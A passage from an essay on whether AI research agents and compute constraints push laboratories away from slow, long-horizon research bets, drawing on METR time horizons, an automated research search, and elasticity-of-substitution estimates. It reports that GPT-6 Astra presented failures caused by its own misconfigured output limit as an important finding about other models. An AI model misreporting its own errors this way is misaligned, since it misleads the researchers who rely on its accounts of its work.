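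The reserve takes little compute from the other directions. They start with about 0.09 GPU-days each instead of 0.1, and are explored about a tenth less deeply in every round. The protected directions can also easily rejoin the contest. After six rounds, about 16 of the others survive with a little under 6 GPU-days each, so the laboratory can compare all 32 at similar depth. But it then has twice as many candidates to take through the later, more compute-intensive rounds.

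The laboratory still has to decide which 16 of the 1,024 to protect. If only one slow direction is good and the laboratory picks at random, it has a 1.6% chance of protecting that direction. At a shadow price of 3 per GPU-day, the reserve displaces quick projects worth about 307. To justify a random reserve, the good direction would therefore have to be worth almost 20,000 after deducting what it takes to finish it. The choice matters much less when good slow directions are common. If one in ten is good, a random 16 will include at least one about 81% of the time.

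The laboratory also has to decide how long to protect each direction, so it still faces a trade-off between many short tests and a few long ones within the reserve. The same 102 GPU-days could give 51 directions 2 GPU-days each, which would triple the chance of including the right one but would be too little if that direction needed 3.

More patience isn't always better, either. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) models a person who can stay with a safe option or try an ambitious one that yields a reward only after a certain amount of effort. A more persistent person tries for longer before going back, which helps if they can reach that threshold. If they can't, they end up with less than someone who gave up sooner, because the extra effort produced nothing and left less time for the safe option. Similarly, if the slow direction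 needed 10 GPU-days, a reserve of 6.4 would be wasted.

The laboratory could instead limit how many proposals it tests. With up to 73 directions, successive halving can still give each one 2 GPU-days before the first cut. Testing 73 means rejecting the other 951 without running any experiment, and if the laboratory picks at random, a slow direction that researchers would have proposed anyway now has only a 7% chance of being tested. Slow directions as a group still do no worse than before, as long as the new proposals are as good on average as the old ones, because the laboratory tests about as many directions as it used to, and just as thoroughly. The harm to slow directions therefore comes from testing every proposal rather than from having more of them, and a laboratory racing a competitor may find it hard not to test them all.

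### Could AI labor improve the choice?

Agents could cheaply do the reading and thinking needed to choose what to protect, and they wouldn't have to be very good at it. Suppose they rank all 1,024 proposals and have an 80% chance of putting the good slow direction in the top tenth. If the laboratory then protects 16 proposals at random from that tenth, it has a 12.5% chance of including the good one, eight times the chance it had before. The direction would now need to be worth about 2,500 instead of almost 20,000.

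Whether agents can rank that well is a different matter. One approach is to learn from past projects. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, replace the straight line in the earlier strategy with a family of curves,

m(t/T)^α

with α between 0 and 1. A smaller α demands more reward early on, so the player drops weak options sooner. If all the options do pay off early, this helps a lot. With α near one half, the penalty for having many options grows roughly with the cube root of k instead of the square root. Blum and colleagues prove that a moderate number of past problems is enough to learn a good α, provided that the new problems resemble the old ones.

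There are two obstacles to using this for long-horizon bets. Even the most patient rule in the family, the straight line at α = 1, drops a flat option almost at once, so the laboratory could only learn from the data how impatient to be. A different family of rules could fix that. The second obstacle is harder to remove, because learning the rule requires complete curves from past projects. A laboratory that drops slow directions early has complete curves mainly for the fast ones, so late success would look rarer in its records than it is. To correct this, it would have to finish some unpromising projects, which would take compute as well as labor.

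The gain from learning may also be modest. Ravichandran reports tests of these rules on learning curves from 27 machine learning datasets, and on most of them the choice of α made little difference compared with the statistical uncertainty.

Agents that help write proposals could make the choice harder. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that AI-assisted proposals are more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If proposals for unusual directions start to read like the others, human and AI reviewers will have less information to tell them apart.

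The economist Joshua Gans has modeled AI as a tool that fills gaps between things people already know. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), limited AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them toward more novel research. On this view, the effects of older tools may be a poor guide to the effects of better ones.

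Agents might help more by shortening the flat stretch than by ranking proposals. If they found a test that showed something about the slow direction after 0.1 GPU-days instead of 2, successive halving would work even with 1,024 entrants, and the laboratory wouldn't need a reserve for that direction. But such tests won't exist for every direction.

### Has AI use narrowed science?

The closest thing to large-scale evidence of crowding out is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, the source of the 4.63% and 22% figures mentioned earlier. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score, which accounts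 for both missed papers and false alarms, of 0.875 out of 1.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a second model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in each of the six disciplines and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by the entropy of their spread over topics, which doesn't depend on a single farthest paper.

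Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that earlier work used AI. They interpret this as many researchers crowding around a few popular results without building on each other's work.

Hao and colleagues got the 4.63% by comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science now covers less ground than it used to. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so they could be much more concentrated without much effect on science as a whole.

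The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the concentration either. Scientists used AI mainly on topics with plenty of data. AI may have drawn them to these topics, or scientists already working on them may have adopted AI because it was useful there. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that their method misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention. They also left out computer science and mathematics. The most common AI methods in their papers were older tools for finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which don't generate large numbers of research proposals.

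So the study is consistent with researchers going where a new tool gives results quickly, which is a looser version of the mechanism in the 1,024 GPU-day example. It doesn't test that mechanism itself. Funding priorities were almost unrelated to where AI use was concentrated, which suggests that researchers could narrow their topics this way without any manager cutting slow projects.

Other studies agree about AI papers but not about science as a whole. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that in most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers is about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked whole fields by measuring how much vocabulary randomly chosen pairs of papers shared, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and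 mathematics, the overlap hardly changed. Computer science papers became more alike, but this began well before large language models became widely available in late 2022 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Health and life science papers appeared to converge sharply after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and author contributions.

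Individual AI papers aren't less original, either. In a sample of more than a million papers, Ding and colleagues found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Both findings can be true, since many papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same few subjects.

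In one case, AI also moved research toward neglected subjects. In July 2021, AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Before that, determining a protein's structure took a long and expensive series of experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold2 had removed an expensive first step in studying the proteins that researchers had been neglecting. Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that early-stage drug development, a later and more applied step, has followed.

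## Do AI research agents persist with slow directions?

A laboratory can set aside compute for a slow direction and still fail to pursue it if its agents keep moving on to something else. Agents can work for a long time without getting tired or worrying about tenure, so optimists expect them to stay with slow directions. But they might still tend to drop an idea after one poor result, and they might be bad at judging which ideas deserve more time.

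The earlier example of a funder with 100 research directions, ten of them good, shows why judgment matters. Each direction costs $4 million to finish, and each success is worth $30 million. If agents decide which directions to finish and never give up on any, the funder loses $100 million. If they keep 60% of the good directions and 40% of the bad ones, they finish 42 directions for $168 million, and the six successes bring in $180 million. Even this rather poor judgment turns the loss into a $12 million profit. In general, the funder makes money if the agents are at least 1.4 times as likely to keep a good direction as a bad one.

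Agents that never abandon a direction are useful to the funder only when finishing every direction is cheap, as it might be for work that is mostly labor. When directions need a lot of compute, someone also has to choose well which ones to pursue.

### How long can agents work?

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time:

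p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon (the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take experts a little under 7 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have now reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

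The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

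None of this measures persistence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent could also work on a task for a week and fail, and that week would not raise its horizon.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain a lot of separate work. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. That takes some endurance, but each fix gives the agent new information, whereas the hard part of a long-horizon bet is continuing when the latest result is no more encouraging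 than the previous ten.

The agents in these tests also have little reason to stop. Each task is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has a definite standard of success. The agent has no competing project that might look more promising.

It isn't clear what a time horizon of several years would mean. METR (2026) notes that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, while the tasks it uses to measure time horizons involve none. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to run a three-year project alone, or it might need regular advice from a manager.

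Data from everyday work inside AI companies suggests much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. But METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and most research is messy.

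### Do agents keep going after poor results?

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

Both habits would be bad for slow directions. An agent that treats its first attempt as final will drop ideas that need several versions and settle for mediocre results it could have improved. An agent that reuses existing ideas stays close to work that already has evidence behind it, and a slow direction has very little evidence.

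These habits may be fairly easy to change, though. A manager can tell an agent to make forty attempts before reporting back, and the agent won't resent the instruction or look for another job, as a human researcher might. As long as the agent follows the instruction, it doesn't matter much whether it would have continued on its own.

So how long agents stay with an idea depends partly on the system people build around them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to show how it handles weak ideas.

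### What happened to weak ideas in an automated search

Si and colleagues at Stanford University had AI models propose research ideas in plain language. A model then turned each idea into code, writing ten versions at once and correcting any that didn't fit the existing program. A cluster of GPUs ran the experiment and returned a score, which the models could use when proposing the next ideas.

They tried this on two problems. The pretraining problem was to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. Each idea got 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and its score depended on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The math problem was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would solve more math problems. Each idea ran on one GPU, also with a fixed time limit.

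Each model searched for ten rounds on each problem, producing 80 pretraining ideas or 50 math ideas per round. A full pretraining search took up to about 2,700 GPU-hours.

The searches improved results on both problems. On the math problem, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On pretraining, the best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

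But people had already cut the pretraining time to 2.1 minutes on a public leaderboard, so the search was much further behind on pretraining. This is presumably partly because people kept improving on one another's records for a long time, while the students had only the length of an assignment. Two problems are weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if automated search were better at finding quick gains than at building on them.

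Two of the three models stopped improving early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best math result in the second round, when it discovered that a simpler training objective worked better than the standard one. It used the simpler objective in every later round but never beat that result. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving for longer, and its best pretraining idea came in round nine. Newer models may do better, but Sonnet's results show that an agent can persist unhelpfully, by staying with a direction that produced an early gain and little improvement afterward.

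The procedure encouraged this. In the round after the first batch, half of the new ideas were variants of earlier ones, and this share grew over time. The system made variants only of ideas that had beaten the baseline (the method the search started from). For the other half, it showed the model a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different.

If a good but slow idea scores slightly below the baseline in its first 25 minutes, the search never develops it further. If the idea appears again, it is only in the list of ideas the model is told to avoid, so the model would have to ignore its instructions to retry it.

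Weak early scores were also common among the more ambitious ideas. Si and colleagues separated ideas that only changed existing settings from ideas that changed the algorithm. The table gives the results for pretraining, where a lower loss is better.

| Model | Settings: average loss | Settings: best loss | Algorithm: average loss | Algorithm: best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
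| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For every model, changes to the algorithm did worse on average than changes to the settings, but their best result was at least as good. A manager who judged the two groups by their averages would have wrongly dropped the algorithm changes, since the purpose of a search like this is to find the best idea. The comparison slightly favors algorithm changes, because they made up between 69% and 91% of the ideas and so had more chances to produce a very good result.

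### Would an archive of weak ideas help?

A search can also archive weak ideas for further development. An idea would then no longer have to beat the baseline before the search could try variants of it. But this might not help slow ideas much unless the search also returns to the same ones.

Suppose an idea beats the baseline only in its fifth version. The archive holds 400 weak ideas, and each round the search picks eight at random and develops a new version of each. Each idea then has a 2% chance per round of getting its next version. Our idea needs four more versions, so reaching the fifth would take about 200 rounds on average, even if nobody added anything else to the archive.

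If the search instead picked eight weak ideas and stayed with them for four rounds, all eight would reach their fifth version. This would take 32 experiments, each running for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 107 GPU-hours in total, which is only 4% of the compute for a full pretraining search. The chance that the eight included the right idea would still be only 2%, so this is the same problem as choosing which directions to protect with a reserve. But the experiments would at least show whether those eight ideas were any good.

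An archive can therefore prevent a weak first score from permanently ruling out an idea. To get through a stretch without improvement, the search also has to run several experiments in a row on the same weak idea, accepting poor scores it could have avoided.

Even then, the 25-minute limit would hide some good ideas. An idea like the two engineers' training method would look bad within that limit in every version, however long the search continued. Si and colleagues also point out that they didn't test whether their best ideas work at larger scale or on other data.

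### Can training make agents avoid slow ideas?

Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to propose better ideas. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B, an open model, and rewarded each idea by its experimental score. Each training round tested 256 ideas on 256 GPUs for the math problem, or 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs for pretraining. They report results for 40 rounds on math, or about 10,000 ideas, and 68 rounds on pretraining, or about 8,700 ideas.

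The average idea improved, with accuracy on the math problem rising from 25.3% to 34.3% when ideas that failed to run were counted as zero. But the best idea in each round fluctuated without clearly improving. This is a poor result for research, because one excellent idea is usually worth more than a hundred that are slightly better than before.

The ideas had become simpler and more alike. At the start of the pretraining experiments, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round made one of two familiar changes, either replacing a standard component of the network with a similar one or averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. By the end, 119 did. The model also wrote much less reasoning before proposing an idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning were less likely to run successfully, and suspect this is because those ideas were more complex.

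The reward helps explain this outcome. On the pretraining problem, an idea earned 1 divided by its loss if its code ran, and nothing if it didn't. Matching the baseline's loss of 3.255 therefore earned 0.307, and the best loss in any of the searches, 3.141, earned 0.318. A model would gain only 0.011 by proposing the best idea in the study instead of one that left performance unchanged, but it would lose the entire 0.307 if the code failed.

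An idea as good as the best one would therefore have to run more than 96% of the time to earn more, on average, than a trivial change that always ran. The math reward penalized risk less, since an idea that reached 69.4% accuracy would need to run only about 69% of the time to earn more, on average, than one that always reached 48.0%. In both cases, though, training favored ideas that were unlikely to fail.

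Rewarding ideas only for their improvement over the baseline might fix some of this. Trivial changes would score zero, and a risky idea would be worth proposing even if it seldom worked. But most ideas would also score zero, which would leave the model with little to learn from. Neither reward gives credit to a slow idea that needs more than one experiment.

Si and colleagues tried several other remedies. They showed the model earlier results, rewarded longer output, and penalized ideas that were too similar. They saw no clear gains in the first few rounds and stopped, so nobody knows what later rounds would have shown. Stopping early was a reasonable way to save GPU time, but it is also how researchers come to abandon directions that take longer to show results.

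These experiments used one fairly small model, so they don't show that the training of leading models has the same effect. There is some reason to worry that it does, because reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and math, where a computer can check solutions automatically. It is harder to use where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models therefore probably get much more practice on tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

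### Can agents tell when to continue?

A manager can make agents continue by instructing them to, but can't give them good judgment that way. METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

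The models are improving, though. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A model that designs good evaluations may still give up on ideas too early or too late.

To make that decision well, an agent has to work out why an experiment failed. GPT-6 Astra did this badly when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) asked it to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

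A mistake like this could easily lead an agent to abandon a good direction. Suppose a new method scores 10% higher than the standard one whenever it finishes, but a badly chosen limit makes 22% of its runs return nothing. If those runs count as zero, its average score will be 14% lower than the standard method's. An agent that kept going without finding the mistake would keep collecting evidence against a method that works.

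Faulty code can have the same effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the math problem, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. At least half of the ideas that ran with Sonnet's code would therefore have scored zero with GPT-5's, regardless of their quality. Si and colleagues note that such failures add noise to the reward and that many promising ideas never ran.

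Cheap labor can help here, as it could with the unstable training runs that Wen and colleagues describe. Before dropping a direction, a lab could have one agent check the code and another rewrite it from scratch. But this wouldn't help with an idea whose early results are correct but uninformative.

Researchers could test this kind of judgment more directly by giving agents problems where the best approach looks worse than the standard one until about the fortieth experiment, and counting how many agents get that far. They would also need problems that look the same at first but where the approach never works. An agent that continues in 90% of both kinds of problem is only persistent, while one that continues in 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second has the judgment that made a profit for the funder.

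Without the second set of problems, the test would flatter stubborn agents in the same way that stories like Prout's flatter stubborn scientists.

### Would every copy give up on the same directions?

Human researchers disagree about which directions are worth pursuing, and this protects slow ideas. If ten laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of dropping a good direction, the chance that all ten drop it is only about 0.1%. Ten copies of one AI model may provide less protection, because they may all make the same mistake.

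METR's results show how similar copies of an agent can be. METR runs an agent six times on each task. It reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have failed on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

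These results measure task completion, but suppose judgments about slow directions follow the same pattern. Every copy would keep a third of the good directions and drop another third. For the remaining third, each copy would independently have a 50% chance of keeping a direction. A single copy would then keep half of the good directions. With ten copies, the chance that at least one would keep a given good direction rises to about 67%, and it stays there with a hundred or a thousand copies.

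A second model with different weaknesses would help more than any number of extra copies of the first. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, only one good direction in nine would always be missed by both, so with many copies of each, at least one copy would favor keeping almost 89% of good directions. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because METR finds that different models' performance is correlated, which suggests that they tend to do worse on the same tasks.

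Different models propose different kinds of ideas. On the math problem, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas only changed existing settings, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's and 4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Ideas from copies of a single model can be much more alike. Before any training on rewards, 40% of Qwen3-30B's pretraining ideas belonged to just two types, even though the model was free to propose anything.

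The models' ideas also overlap with those of human researchers. Si and colleagues noticed several that closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models hadn't searched the literature. They take this as a sign that AI could contribute to research at the frontier, which seems right. It could also mean that the models tend to propose directions people are already pursuing, in which case they would do little for neglected ones.

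A laboratory can avoid relying on the copies' shared judgment of which directions are promising by giving each agent a different direction and telling it to continue for a fixed number of experiments, much as Wen and colleagues assigned their agents different starting points. But when the fixed period ends, somebody has to decide which directions to renew. If copies of the same model decide, they may again reject the same third of the good ones.

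## Is compute what ends AI research projects early?

Whoever decides which research directions to renew, whether a person or an AI model, will usually have to weigh them against other uses of the same chips. AI agents add to the demand for those chips, because a laboratory can use an hour of GPU time to train a test model or to run the agents that design the test, but not both.

### How much compute do agents use?

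OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

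According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has recently doubled about once a month, which can't go on for long. Suppose 3,000 researchers use an average of $2,000 a day, or $1.5 billion over a working year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, and reports that research and development took roughly half of its compute in 2025. If that share stays the same in 2026, the agents use 6% of the research and development budget for compute. Four more doublings would bring them to 96% and leave almost nothing for experiments. Running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but even at half the price, they would reach 96% only a month later.

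Newer chips somewhat ease the competition for compute between agents and experiments. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares the growth in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over the same period. The average unit of compute can therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so an hour of agent labor uses about 43% less compute. A laboratory might use the freed compute to run more experiments or many more agents.

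### Could a laboratory afford the long bets?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 9.6% of the R&D compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

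The two engineers' $40 million training run would have been less than 1% of OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion. Some tests cost much more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the low end of both ranges comes to about $170 million. Testing an idea once at that scale would have used nearly 4% of the $4.5 billion.

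So a leading company usually has enough compute for any particular long bet. A manager who says there is no compute for it normally means that other projects are expected to yield more per chip. How much cheap labor changes that ranking depends on whether labor can replace compute.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on labor and half on compute, and the price of labor then halves. If the elasticity is 2, the laboratory will use four times as much labor per unit of compute, and labor's share of its spending will rise to two-thirds. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much labor per unit of compute, and labor's share will fall to about 41%. If the elasticity is 0, the mix won't change. Economists call the inputs substitutes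 when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

A standard formula for research output Y from compute K and labor L is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity. The halves mean that labor and compute matter equally at the start. The table shows how many times faster research becomes when labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
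|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The ceilings in the last column also imply limits on how far labor can shrink an experiment. If unlimited labor makes research at most 5.7 times faster with the same compute, producing the old result still takes at least 1/5.7 of the compute. For the engineers, a $40 million compute bill would fall to about $7 million at best. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall to $20 million, and with an elasticity of 0 it wouldn't fall at all. At 1 or above, agents could in principle reduce the bill without limit. These are averages over a whole field, and a single project can be far from the average.

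More labor makes compute more valuable whether the two are substitutes or complements. With 1,000 times the labor, the formula makes an extra unit of compute about nine times as valuable at an elasticity of either 0.71 or 2.58. Every project then has to justify its compute use against that higher value. It can get by with less compute only if labor is a good substitute.

### Two estimates that disagree

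Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each they put together the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting GPUs and the compute used for research. They then fit the equation

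ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If companies moved heavily toward compute as it became cheap relative to wages, σ will be high.

The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try a version in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute in the company's training runs. In that version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

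An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company increases its compute per researcher 300-fold. It seems to have readily replaced labor with compute, with an elasticity of about 2.5. But if the largest models have also become 300 times bigger, an experiment at their scale costs 30 times as much as before, and the company runs the same number per researcher. Measured by these experiments, the elasticity of substitution is zero.

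Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first has better data. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Later figures from Denain and the same Wu suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final training runs as on them, Z.ai seven times as much and MiniMax three and a half times. The estimates allow for lasting differences between companies, but changes in a company's ratio over time could distort them. With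 ratios this varied, it is hard to believe that each company's stayed constant for a decade.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently. The second estimate ranges from −0.77 to 0.13 across their checks, which implies strong complements in all of them.

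If the elasticity is 2.58, cheap agents should keep many compute-heavy long bets going by finding ways to test them with fewer chips. If it is near 0 for near-frontier experiments, bets that need them will be as hard to fund as ever, while bets that can be tested on small models may benefit a great deal. Neither estimate covers a period in which AI did much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, leaves the experiment bottleneck to future work.

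### Does compute hold back research as a whole?

Economists and AI researchers have debated the elasticity mostly because it matters for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Epoch AI argued that if labor and experiments are complements, this acceleration could last only until compute ran short. It had no good estimate for AI research, so it pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 would limit AI software progress to about six times its current speed. Progress would then slow, because new ideas get harder to find and need more experiments.

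In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubt that an intelligence explosion is plausible, discuss the importance of more hardware and complementary innovations. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* extends the point to other fields, where research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

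Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. Economists typically estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so using it to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labor is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. And the estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI may also provide better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

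AI companies also have options that a washing machine factory lacks. They can run smaller tests, design better ones and stop failing runs early. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times the current speed implausible, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times or higher. Interviews from before capable agents arrived loosely fit this view. Most of the researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly. They presumably wouldn't have expected this if they had thought compute was the only constraint.

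Davidson also argues in Forethought's note that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same compute. Davidson says the world's capacity for experiments near the size of the largest models has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. This weighs against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

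That last point is weaker than it seems, because an individual company can keep its number of experiments steady. If it uses as much compute on experiments as on its largest run, it can run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, however large the run becomes. The worldwide number of experiments could fall just because fewer companies can afford the largest runs.

Davidson seems to put the most weight on a different argument, that AI can improve by many routes, such as better data, better software around the model, or ideas that work at small scale, and that a company needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck. This is a good argument about the overall speed of progress, but it also implies that managers would favor the routes where cheap labor achieves most and neglect slow directions that need large, compute-heavy experiments. AI could then improve very quickly while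 nobody tested the engineers' idea.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that use the same total compute, 10 million H100-years, but have very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
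| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company that hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

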